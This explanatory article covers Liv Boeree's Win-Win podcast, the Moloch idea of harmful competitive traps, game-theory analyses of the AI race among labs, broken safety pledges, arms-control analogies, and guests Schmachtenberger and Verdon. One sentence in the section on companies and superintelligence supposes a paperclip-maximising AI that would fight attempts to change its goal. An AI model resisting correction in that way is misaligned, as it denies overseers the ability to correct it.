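# Liv Boeree's Win-Win podcast on Moloch, game theory and AI risk

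## Liv Boeree, her podcast and the idea of Moloch

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and former professional poker player who hosts Win-Win, an interview podcast about competition. She argues that many of the world's worst problems come less from bad people than from badly designed contests, in which each competitor does something harmful because a rival will do it anyway. The race to build advanced AI is one of her main examples. She calls the incentives behind such contests Moloch, after a biblical god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the name this meaning in 2014.

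### From poker to AI risk

Boeree took a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester and came to poker in 2005 as a contestant on a reality television show. In April 2010 she won €1.25 million in the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo. In 2017 she and Igor Kurganov, another professional, won a World Series of Poker bracelet in a tag-team event. She retired in November 2019 but entered a World Series event in the Bahamas in December 2024, where she finished fourth and won $2.8 million, then the largest tournament prize any woman had won.

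Her interest in AI risk grew out of charity work. In *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she recalls that around 2014 a group of Swiss philosophers introduced her and several other poker players to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. That year she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, whose members, mostly poker players and investors, pledge at least 2% of their income to charities that the organisation picks for cost-effectiveness. By July 2020 it had raised over $14 million for causes including malaria prevention, animal welfare and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Boeree began to voice concern about AI in 2015, before her podcast started and ChatGPT was released. In 2020 she became an ambassador for Longview Philanthropy,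 which advises large donors on reducing the risk of global catastrophes.

### The podcast

In her podcast *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, Boeree aims to examine humanity's biggest problems through game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Her slogan for it is "Don't hate the players, change the game!" Episode 0 is a conversation with the systems thinker Daniel Schmachtenberger from March 2023, but Boeree gave it that number later, and another podcast still introduced Win-Win as newly launched in November 2023.

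Most episodes are long interviews with a single guest. Recent ones run from a little over half an hour to two and a half hours. Some of these were held in front of an audience, and Kurganov occasionally co-hosts. AI comes up constantly, but Boeree has also given whole episodes to nuclear power, free speech and the state of Britain. Episode 55, of 1 April 2026, was instead an "anti-debate", in which two opponents on AI regulation had to state each other's case fairly and then look for a position both could accept.

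Episode 53, in February 2026, was Boeree's first paid partnership, with Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the AI race she criticises. She disclosed the arrangement in the episode notes and said the views were her own.

It is hard to tell how many people listen to Win-Win. In early 2026, its Apple Podcasts page showed an average rating of 5 out of 5 from only 21 ratings, and in mid-March 2026 its Castbox page listed 154 subscribers and 3,890 plays. These numbers are tiny, but they are a poor guide to the show's total reach because they exclude viewers on YouTube, where Boeree also publishes it.

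### Alexander's essay

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) begins with the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which blames Moloch for prisons, smokestacks and armies. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of it but doesn't quite fit. He reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it, and the answer is that nobody does. On this reading, the demon is useful because picturing the system as an agent makes it obvious how far it is from being one.

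Alexander illustrates the idea with an invented country. Every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any person who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the arrangement, including the leaders, but it lasts because the others would kill whoever stopped first.

Alexander then gives fourteen real or stylised examples. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Two prisoners who inform on each other are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice. Alexander calls the many-player version a multipolar trap, and Boeree has renamed it a Moloch trap. In such a trap, each competitor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off once everyone does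 it. A factory owner who would like to pay decent wages can't, because rivals with lower costs would bankrupt the business. Countries buy missiles that sit in silos because their neighbours buy them too. In each case, someone discovers that giving up a shared value brings an advantage, and the others copy the move or drop out. In the end, everyone has lost the value and is in about the same relative position as before.

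Why, then, is life not already unbearable? Alexander finds four things that hold the process back:

- Spare resources. When there is plenty to go round, people can afford art and kindness without losing out to those who do without them.
- Physical limits. A slave whom the owner starves works badly, so even a ruthless owner has a reason to stop somewhere.
- The partial overlap between winning and serving people. Companies have to please customers, and politicians have to please voters.
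- Coordination, by which he means agreements plus some way of enforcing them.

He argues that technology weakens the first three. Machines don't need sleep, minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any surplus, and a plantation owner with robot pickers no longer has a reason to care what workers want. Better communication may help coordination for a while, but no agreement will bind something more powerful than all its signatories combined.

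Alexander's startling solution is for humanity to build a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is so far ahead of everything else that it can permanently suppress all competition. He calls it a "Gardener over the entire universe". His account of the problem is much more persuasive than this solution. His closest real-world model for the gardener is an absolute monarch, who supposedly no longer has to compete, but a monarch depends on generals and officials and has to keep competing with rivals for their loyalty. Alexander also acknowledges that one-man rule risks producing a Stalin. And if the outcome depends on which AI gets far ahead first, every developer who trusts their own values has a reason to hurry. Boeree accepts Alexander's account of the problem, but when interviewers ask her for grounds for hope, she points to treaties such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying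 chemicals.

### The fish farms

Boeree likes to retell the essay's clearest example, which comes from Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), Alexander's repost of an older critique of the view that free markets always beat regulation. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

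If *k* farms pollute, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm that runs its filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Polluting farms (*k*) | A polluter earns | A filtering farm earns | Whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

If *k* farms already pollute, an owner who still filters earns 700 − *k* dollars. Switching off the filter raises the number of polluters to *k* + 1, and the owner then earns 1,000 − (*k* + 1), or 999 − *k*. The gain is $299 no matter how many others pollute. Universal pollution is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and a thousand owners who each reason correctly end up with nothing, when they could have had $700 each by all filtering.

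The result comes from an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. The polluter saves $300 and bears $1 of the damage, while the other 999 farms bear $999. Each switch therefore costs the farms a combined $700, so the last column falls in a straight line.

Alexander's remedy is for one farmer, Steve, to declare himself King of the Lake and punish polluters. If polluters are certain to be caught, any fine above $299 a month makes polluting a losing choice, and if the fine deters everyone, nobody pays it. If the king catches only one polluter in ten, the fine has to exceed $2,990. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), Boeree and Spencer Greenberg likewise agree that doping at the Olympics stops being worthwhile only when the expected penalty is large enough.

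In Alexander's telling, a voluntary pact fails because one farmer, Mike, refuses to join and earns $999 a month while everyone else earns $699, so the others gradually leave the pact too. But the outcome depends on how the farmers write the pact. If it bound its signatories and took effect only once all thousand had signed, Mike would earn $700 a month by signing and nothing by refusing, because his refusal would leave the lake ruined. Greenberg mentions the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as a device of this kind, since backers pay only if enough others do. The farmers would still need a way to enforce the pact after signing it.

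Alexander answers that real fishermen don't manage it, and cites the collapse of Canada's northern cod. That example also weakens the case for the King of the Lake, because Canada was already setting quotas for the fishery and set them too high. There is also a good deal of evidence that people can manage it. The economist Elinor Ostrom, whose field research is the subject of *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*, asked whether rational people are "hopelessly trapped" in such dilemmas, and documented fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had written and policed their own rules for generations. The arithmetic of the lake is correct for people who cannot make binding agreements, but how often real competitors are in that position is an empirical question.

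### What Boeree changed

Boeree defines Moloch as the god of unhealthy competition, whereas Alexander writes about traps. She considers competition itself neutral and often excellent. She credits it with much of human progress and cites the Olympics as a contest that leaves the world better off. For her, a contest is healthy when it has alignment, meaning that the rewards to each player match the good of the whole. (In AI research, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want.) In Hear This Idea, she adds that no real game is zero-sum (one side's gains exactly equal the other's losses), because even a chess match has externalities. The players may learn something or become friends.

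Her second addition is psychological. Somebody has to make the first selfish move, and Boeree counts the mindset behind it, a fixation on winning the narrow game in front of you, as part of Moloch. She says she had this mindset herself when she was younger and "pathologically" competitive. The way out of a trap is therefore either to redesign the rules or to get enough players to see where the game is heading and accept a short-term loss for the good of the whole. She told Greenberg that some traps are weaker than they look. For example, she gained followers when she took a stand against beauty filters on Instagram.

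Boeree therefore sets another character, WinWin, against Moloch. She had already paired the two by March 2023, when a chapter of Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023) covered both. WinWin is playful and a little mischievous, loves a contest, and knows when to compete and when to cooperate. Boeree told Greenberg that she can't supply mathematically rigorous solutions and is offering an ethos instead, and she called the whole thing "hand-wavy".

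On the lake, an ethos would have to be strong to prevent pollution. An owner who switches off a filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total, so owners will leave their filters running only if they value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an early reply to the essay, accuses Alexander of assuming wholly selfish people and suggests that 95% selfishness would be enough to change the outcome. On the lake it would not, because owners who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents would weigh $50 of harm against a $299 gain and pollute. If instead one owner in twenty filtered out of principle, those fifty would each lose $250 a month while the polluters each made $50. But if the filter cost only $50, owners who valued a neighbour's dollar at five cents would all keep filtering. The goodwill Boeree hopes to spread can therefore be enough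 when restraint takes little sacrifice, but she needs rules as well for the harder cases.

### How much the name covers

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg asked whether Moloch is absent from a one-party state, where nobody competes. Boeree replied that people disagree, but that for simplicity she prefers to keep the word for systems with many competing agents. She said a dystopian dictatorship might still be the end product of a Molochian process in which the most ruthless power-seeker won, while a benevolent one would not count because its end state is desirable. She excluded serial killers because Moloch doesn't require sadism, only people playing by the rules of a bad game. She didn't think she could answer with any certainty about harmful belief systems, but said some might qualify, because ideas compete to spread and how well they spread may have little to do with whether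 they are good for people.

These answers are reasonable and candid, but the reply about dictatorships reveals a problem with the term. If the same process counts as Molochian only when it ends badly, the word is starting to label outcomes rather than explain them. Boeree concedes that telling healthy from unhealthy competition requires moral philosophy and is "a bit speculative", though she trusts most people's intuitions about it.

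Her definition also covers cases that differ from the fish farms. The farmers harm one another, so each has a reason to want a King of the Lake, but many externalities fall on outsiders. When Greenberg asked for a trap that people had escaped from the bottom up, without a government forcing them, Boeree tentatively offered the moral turn against slavery. But slavery harmed the enslaved, who were not part of the slaveholders' competition. The slaveholders were not harming one another and had no common interest in coordinating on a ban. Calling this a Moloch trap suggests that the competitors would welcome a way out, which can't be assumed when the harm falls on outsiders.

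Even true traps need different remedies. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, if everyone stopped on the same morning, nobody would have a reason to start again, so one announcement that everyone believed would be enough. It would not be enough on the lake, where each owner would be $299 better off switching their own filter back off that afternoon. Boeree told Greenberg that Moloch is "arguably" the source of the world's biggest problems, then dropped the "arguably" later in the same answer. The claim is easier to defend if "Moloch" covers more kinds of problem, but the broader term is less useful for choosing a remedy.

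## Boeree's videos, interviews and TED talk on the AI race

### The Moloch films

Boeree's first film on the subject, *Moloch: The Beauty Wars*, is about the filters that retouch faces on Instagram and came out around autumn 2021. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Liv Boeree* (2022), an interview released that August, she said the film was nearly a year old and that she was still making the second, then called "The Attention Wars", which seems to have become *Moloch: The Media Wars*. The second film was out by 30 March 2023, when she linked to both from *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (Boeree and Schmachtenberger, 2023), a long video conversation in the same series.

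She described the filter trap to Hear This Idea. While trying to build a following, she found that a filtered photo drew more likes than an unfiltered one. Everyone she was competing with had the same incentive. Once they all use filters, nobody stands out, but the harm remains. She stopped liking her own unfiltered face, and her followers were comparing themselves with a face that didn't exist. Other influencers told her the filters made them feel terrible too, but there were far too many influencers to agree to stop. She added that suspicion is enough to keep the contest going, since an influencer who thinks her rivals use filters has a reason to use them herself. Alexander's fish farmers, by contrast, earn more by polluting whatever they think the others are doing.

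The second film covers news and social media, where everyone competes for attention. Boeree said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that anger works best online because angry people comment and share, while frightened or disgusted people tend to turn away. An editor who would prefer calm coverage still has to compete with outlets that provoke readers.

### From poker to the race for AGI

Boeree learned game theory by playing poker. She told Fridman that professionals now spend the time between sessions running simulators that play billions of imaginary hands and converge on strategies close to a Nash equilibrium. Her simple example is rock, paper, scissors, where a player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited. If the opponent throws rock too often, the player can win more by throwing more paper, but then becomes predictable too.

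Playing the equilibrium strategy protects a poker player. Poker is zero-sum, so no style of play can make the whole table poorer, leaving aside the casino's cut. In a Moloch trap, the players end up worse off as a group because they all play the equilibrium strategy.

Boeree mentioned AI only briefly in that part of the Fridman interview, calling the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) "kind of potentially a Molochi situation". She no longer hedged a year later, when she told Clearer Thinking that Google DeepMind had once been the only company in the race, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had then joined, and that each new entrant pushed the companies to spend more on progress and less on safety.

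She made the full case at a TED conference in October 2023, and TED released the talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (Boeree, 2023), on 9 November. Her argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company that builds AGI first stands to gain enormously.
2. Safety testing takes time.
3. No company can trust its rivals to spend that time.
4. A company that spends it anyway may lose to a less careful one, so even a chief executive who cares about safety cuts it back.

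Investors add to the pressure, Boeree argues, because they want returns sooner than a benevolent mission can supply them.

Boeree's case against the AI race depends on alignment being hard. In *Liv Boeree*, a January 2024 interview with the cardiologist Eric Topol (the transcript mistakenly says 2023), she said that if it were trivially easy to align powerful AI and prevent accidents, she would want more competition, because it would bring the benefits sooner. But she had seen no compelling argument that the current course was good enough, and going faster doesn't help anyone who is heading the wrong way.

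She also told Topol why she was so bothered by a remark that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made about Google: "I want people to know we made them dance." It reminded her of her own cut-throat mindset as a young poker player, which she still thinks can be useful in a game with clear boundaries, where everyone has opted in and little harm reaches outsiders. The builders of AGI are also putting at risk people who never opted in.

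### A game with two labs

Whether safety has to lose depends on what each lab would do if it could trust the other. In this example, two imaginary labs can each be careful or race. The payoffs are made up, and each number is what one lab gets given both labs' choices. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will.

| | Prisoner's dilemma, rival careful | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Assurance game, rival careful | Assurance game, rival races |
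|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Lab races | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab scores one point more by racing than by taking care, whatever the rival does. Even a lab that was certain the rival would keep a promise to take care would therefore race, and both would finish with 2 points when they could have had 3. A fine of more than one point for racing would make care the better choice, whatever the rival does.

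In the assurance game, a lab would rather be careful alongside a careful rival than race ahead alone, perhaps because its directors think a botched AGI would ruin them too. This game has two Nash equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both racing. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is the better choice when *p* is above one half, so both labs will hold back without the threat of fines if each believes the other is more likely than not to do so.

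Boeree usually describes Moloch as acting on a many-player prisoner's dilemma, but the chief executive in her talk is in an assurance game: he or she wants to put safety first but speeds up for fear of what the others will do. This should be encouraging, since building trust takes less effort than enforcement, but trust gets harder as the field grows. Boeree gave Clearer Thinking the example of a runner who thinks each of 30 opponents has a 5% chance of doping. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one opponent dopes is 79%. Suppose, similarly, that one lab racing ahead is enough to make caution a losing choice for the others. A lab that is 90% sure that each rival will be cautious can be 81% sure that two will be, but only 48% sure that seven will be, which is already below the threshold. This supports her complaint about new entrants.

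The payoffs leave out everyone who doesn't work for or own a lab. Trust between labs can therefore end the race without settling how careful they should be. Two labs could trust each other completely, collect their 4 points each, and still take a risk with other people's lives that those people would refuse.

### Karnofsky's tigers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, disagrees with this view of the race. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he rated humanity's handling of AGI close to 0 out of 10 and said he would like things to move more slowly. But he argues that too many of the other players don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and wouldn't slow down even if everyone else did. He thinks they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, and that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his fears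 stayed away from AI companies. In his view, a safety-minded lab that keeps competing is no more defecting in a prisoner's dilemma than someone in the wilderness who fights back against tigers.

He is right on the narrow point. In either game, a lab whose rival is certain to race gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful, and it has no willing partner to betray.

But every lab can reason the same way. If two labs in an assurance game each believe the other is set on racing, both will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right. Karnofsky's argument therefore needs good evidence of what the rivals want, which their behaviour in the race can't provide. He also has a large financial stake in the answer, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

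If he is right about the rivals, building trust between labs won't help much. Evidence of danger might, at least with those who race because they doubt the risk. Rules that bind everyone would also help, and he and Boeree agree on that. He told Wiblin that he sees no way to reduce the risk to a low level unless government policy plays an important part.

### Willing leaders and broken pledges

For AI, Boeree's TED talk focuses more on persuading the people who run the labs than on changing the rules. She says smart regulation may help, but lab leaders have the most influence. She wants them to admit the risks, accept some sacrifice, and start a race to the top in which companies compete on security standards and commitment to alignment research.

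When Boeree posted the talk on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, a commenter who works on alignment and game theory praised all of it except the advice to leaders. Leaders who refused to play Moloch's game might get fired, the commenter pointed out, and suggested that the outcome depends on how free they are to refuse and what they would lose by it, perhaps in combination with their willingness. This seems right, and it makes the advice more relevant to whoever can reduce what leaders would lose. Boards are constrained too. Eight days after TED released the talk, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Whatever the board's reasons were, its formal power to change course turned out to be weak.

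In her talk, Boeree gave some labs credit for moving in the right direction. Topol recalled OpenAI's promise of 20% of its resources for alignment, and remarked that these were still only words. In July 2023, OpenAI had set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share.

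The talk also welcomed Anthropic's scaling policy, which has had a more mixed history. The original September 2023 version required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic applied stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In February 2026, however, it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued, almost exactly as Boeree's imaginary chief executive does, that stopping alone while others pressed ahead would not make the world safer.

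Karnofsky's experience with farm animals suggests why some pledges survive. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy got many food companies to promise cage-free eggs, and he told Wiblin that perhaps half of the companies or more had kept their promises. He thinks this worked only because the change was cheap for them. He hopes that labs will likewise find safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, and that a reputation for responsibility will help a lab to recruit, which would push the others to improve. This would give labs a motive to join the race to the top that Boeree describes. It also counts against her second premise, since safety measures that take very little time needn't make a lab lose. But a fifth of a lab's computing power is expensive, and a halt to training is about the most expensive promise a lab can make, so these are the promises that need outside enforcement.

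### Three treaties

Boeree told Hear This Idea that regulation has been the best tool so far for restraining industries whose profits conflict with the public good, such as casinos and polluters, and that AI needs some too. But she is wary of too much central power. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she described a choice between centralised systems, which risk producing a dictator like Stalin, and fully distributed ones, which can't coordinate and are very vulnerable to Moloch.

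Her evidence that the world can manage it is mainly three international agreements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, the cheap and useful gases that were destroying the ozone layer. As with AI, companies profited from a product whose harm fell on the whole world. But industry found substitutes, as Boeree notes, and fridges without CFCs still keep food cold, whereas a lab that slows down has no substitute for being first. The protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them. It would be a good model for AI if safe systems turned out to be nearly as cheap and capable as unsafe ones, which depends on how hard alignment is.

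Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel, because the rivals feared each other. By Boeree's figures, the world's stock of warheads fell from about 60,000 to 12,000 or 13,000. But two governments owned nearly all of them, and inspectors could count missiles. Each side could also give up thousands of warheads and still have enough to destroy the other, so the cuts did little to reduce its security. A lab that delays its best model, by contrast, gives up what it is competing for. Such agreements can also expire, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, did in February 2026.

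AI is also harder to inspect. Large data centres are easy to find, but an outsider can't tell what the computers inside are training, and labs guard their methods. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, mentioned a proposal from arms control that might help. It is a way to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design, using techniques related to zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Boeree liked the idea but wondered whether near-perfect information about an opponent would make the world more or less stable.

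Boeree cites Argentina as a country that stepped out of the nuclear race, and it is a better precedent than she makes it sound. Argentina and Brazil had both run secretive nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they went beyond restraint by setting up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, as two players in an assurance game should.

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, reserves the continent for peaceful purposes such as science. Its lesson for AI is mostly about timing, because the signatories settled the rules before anyone was making serious money from Antarctica's minerals, which lie under ice in a place Boeree describes as very cold. AI companies, by contrast, already have investors, customers and products.

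Governments made all of these agreements. The agreements support Boeree's claim that coordination is possible, but they fit less well with her view that the players have the most influence over AI, because no comparable success on her list came from competitors who decided among themselves to behave better.

### The calls of 2026

In 2026 some people in the AI industry began asking for rules. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with backing from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place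 evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

These statements are some evidence that the leaders of the biggest labs are not tigers, because someone who wanted to race regardless would have no reason to ask for a speed limit. The evidence is weak, since a chief executive who expects no law to pass loses little by supporting one. It also doesn't show whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Players in either game do better when everyone is careful than when everyone races, so they would vote for a binding rule in both cases. It would be much more informative if a lab slowed down first, trusting the others to follow.

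Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because rich labs can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. It is less convincing as an objection to the waiting period, since the labs with the strongest models would have to do most of the waiting.

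The 90-day wait is also the part of the plan that best fits Boeree's diagnosis. A lab that waited alone would give its rivals three months to gain on it. If every lab waited, each would keep its position and have more time for testing. But an American law wouldn't stop a lab in China from using those months, so the law would preserve the order only among the labs it covered.

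## Two guests with opposed views of competition: Daniel Schmachtenberger and Guillaume Verdon

Proposals to slow the AI labs assume that the competition between them does harm. Daniel Schmachtenberger agrees, and sees the AI race as one symptom of a fault in the whole economy. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks competition is how a civilisation corrects its mistakes, and he worries more about the people who want to restrain AI. E/acc favours faster technological progress, including in AI, and opposes central control of it.

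### The metacrisis

Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of global catastrophic risks. His 90-minute conversation with Boeree, Win-Win Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023), has about 266,000 views. Boeree re-released it in February 2025 as episode 0.

Schmachtenberger calls the world's predicament the metacrisis. He argues that the risks that could ruin the whole world are growing in both number and probability. Earlier civilisations also collapsed, but the damage stayed local. The atomic bomb was the first technology that could destroy everything quickly, and industry is doing it slowly by digging up materials and turning them into waste.

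He traces these dangers to a single cause, which is that competitors gain in the short term by using more powerful technology and leaving others to bear the harm. Fixing one crisis at a time therefore tends to worsen another. His best example is the order that followed the Second World War. It kept the great powers from fighting a nuclear war, partly through a growing, closely connected world economy, but that economy also used up more of the planet and let a failure in one place spread to the rest. Meanwhile, dangerous technology spread far beyond the two superpowers that had once deterred each other.

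The example is good, but blaming a single cause is too simple. Manufacturers sold CFCs for more than forty years before chemists discovered in 1974 that the gases could destroy ozone. Competition helps to explain why companies were slow to stop, but they started selling CFCs without knowing the harm. The Soviet Union drained most of the Aral Sea to water cotton under central planning, without market competition. Schmachtenberger could answer that the Soviet Union was competing with the West, but if any background rivalry is enough, it's hard to think of a disaster that wouldn't fit.

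### A market that counts one thing

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser thought experiment, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them, including people. Schmachtenberger says the market is already such a machine, with capital in place of paperclips. It turns forests, labour and ideas into money, using the intelligence of the millions of people who respond to prices and profits. Profit attracts investment, which expands whatever made the profit, without anyone having to be in charge.

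Deforestation, one of the examples in the conversation, shows how the steps fit together. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a tree's timber sells for $500, while the standing tree is worth $2,000 to the rest of the world because it stores carbon and holds soil. A logger gains nothing by sparing the tree if somebody else will fell it, which is the Moloch trap. The market price covers only the timber, because nobody has to pay for the benefits of the standing tree. If felling and hauling the tree costs $600, it still survives, because logging it would lose money. But if the logging company buys software that finds the best trees and plans the cheapest routes, and the cost drops to $300, felling the tree earns the company $200 and destroys $2,000 of value.

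The software in this example has no goals of its own and is nowhere near AGI, which is Schmachtenberger's main point about AI. He and Boeree spend much of the conversation on risks that come before AGI. He also thinks AI differs from earlier tools because it improves all the others, and because everyone with an incentive to use it will do so for their own purposes. Boeree made the same argument about particular industries on Hear This Idea, where she said AI could make companies better at marketing alcohol and gave methamphetamine dealers as the extreme case.

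The argument stops working if the logging company has to pay for the $2,000 of damage, because it would then leave the tree alone whether felling cost $600 or $300. Technology can also make it cheaper to enforce such charges. Brazil cut annual clearing in the Amazon by about four-fifths between 2004 and 2012, partly by using satellite images to send inspectors to fresh clearings. Boeree allows for this when she tells Hear This Idea that AI might speed up both fossil-fuelled growth and the search for clean energy, which she calls "a race of exponentials".

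Schmachtenberger's proposals for AI are sensible but general. He wants technologists to take arguments about risk as seriously as opportunities, and to connect their analysis to how companies and governments make decisions. He also wants companies to pursue broader and longer-term goals than profit, governments to cooperate across borders, and everyone to be cautious where a mistake would cause fast, irreversible harm. He thinks the world is heading for either catastrophe or a surveillance state that prevents catastrophe by controlling everybody. He wants a "third attractor", a stable future that avoids both and has checks on power.

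This describes what a solution has to avoid, with little detail on how to reach it. A lab that adopted a broader goal on its own would be in the trap he describes. Boeree returned to the third attractor in a later episode with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute. Boeree's notes for that episode are more specific about means, including prediction markets, cryptocurrency and decentralised forms of defence.

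### Are companies anything like a superintelligence?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks the comparison with AI is badly wrong, at least for companies. In a comment that Hear This Idea reproduced in its show notes, he calls corporations "extremely stupid" and argues that a million employees are far less than a million times as capable as one. In his view, companies are powerful because they are large, can do many things at once and don't have to die.

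His second argument is that selection is weaker among companies than among viruses because companies can't copy themselves reliably. Fitter variants of the COVID virus repeatedly drove out the others, but no well-run company takes over most of the business world. In a standard formula from animal breeding, the improvement from one generation to the next equals the advantage of the parents chosen to breed, multiplied by the fraction of it that their offspring inherit. If the firms that survive each recession are 20% more productive than average and their successors inherit a tenth of that advantage, productivity rises by 2% a round, or about 10% after five rounds. If the successors inherit all of it, as an exact copy of a computer program would, productivity rises by about 149% after five rounds.

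The show notes also quote data from the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West. They examined more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows, which West blames on bureaucracy.

All this is convincing about companies, but Schmachtenberger was talking about the market as a whole, where prices can combine what millions of people know even if every firm is badly run. The comparison is weak at that level for other reasons. A machine for turning human effort into capital would hardly have let working hours fall so far. In the 1870s, workers in industrialising countries typically worked around 3,000 hours a year, and in most rich countries they now work well under 2,000. People also change what the market counts. American emissions of sulphur dioxide have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, largely because Congress made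 polluters cut them. A paperclip maximiser would fight any attempt to change its goal. Companies do lobby against rules that cost them money, but they often lose.

The host of Hear This Idea put a version of Gwern's objection to Boeree, asking why no single company had taken over the world if the arguments about AI apply to companies. Boeree wasn't sure that the peace would last another 50 years, or that it would have lasted this long without regulation. She also thinks people are borrowing from the future, because the prices of oil and the rare materials in phones don't reflect how fast they are running out.

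But more importantly, she agreed. She thinks many inefficiencies in large companies come from human limits, such as slowness, bias and concern for status, and sees no reason to expect those inefficiencies in a system of many AI agents. She would even expect the system's output to grow faster than the number of agents.

That last guess is doubtful. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, a thousand agents working in parallel can finish it at most about ten times faster than one. Agents copied from one model may also share its blind spots. Boeree's argument doesn't depend on the guess, however. It only requires AI systems to waste less effort than companies do, and a good system can be copied exactly, which removes the obstacle Gwern considers decisive. His objection is therefore a good reason to be calm about companies run by people, but not about those run by AI.

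### Verdon's appeal to physics

Verdon does not appear in Boeree's episode lists, which run to April 2026 with a few gaps, but he has argued his case on many other shows. He led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before founding Extropic, a start-up that designs unconventional computer chips. He posted online as Based Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. According to Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements". According to the notes to Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024), he thinks the people who fear AI are taking humanity in the worst possible direction.

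His slogans can sound like religion. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes one in which he tells other AI builders that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". There is an argument underneath. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 manifesto written with a pseudonymous co-founder, he says the movement follows the "will of the universe", by which he means a physical bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. It goes roughly like this:

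1. When energy flows through matter, structures that absorb it and give it off as heat tend to form and persist.
2. Living things are structures of this kind, and so are companies and civilisations.
3. Competition between them favours the ones that capture more energy and adapt faster.
4. Intelligence helps with both, so AI is the next step, and people should speed it up.

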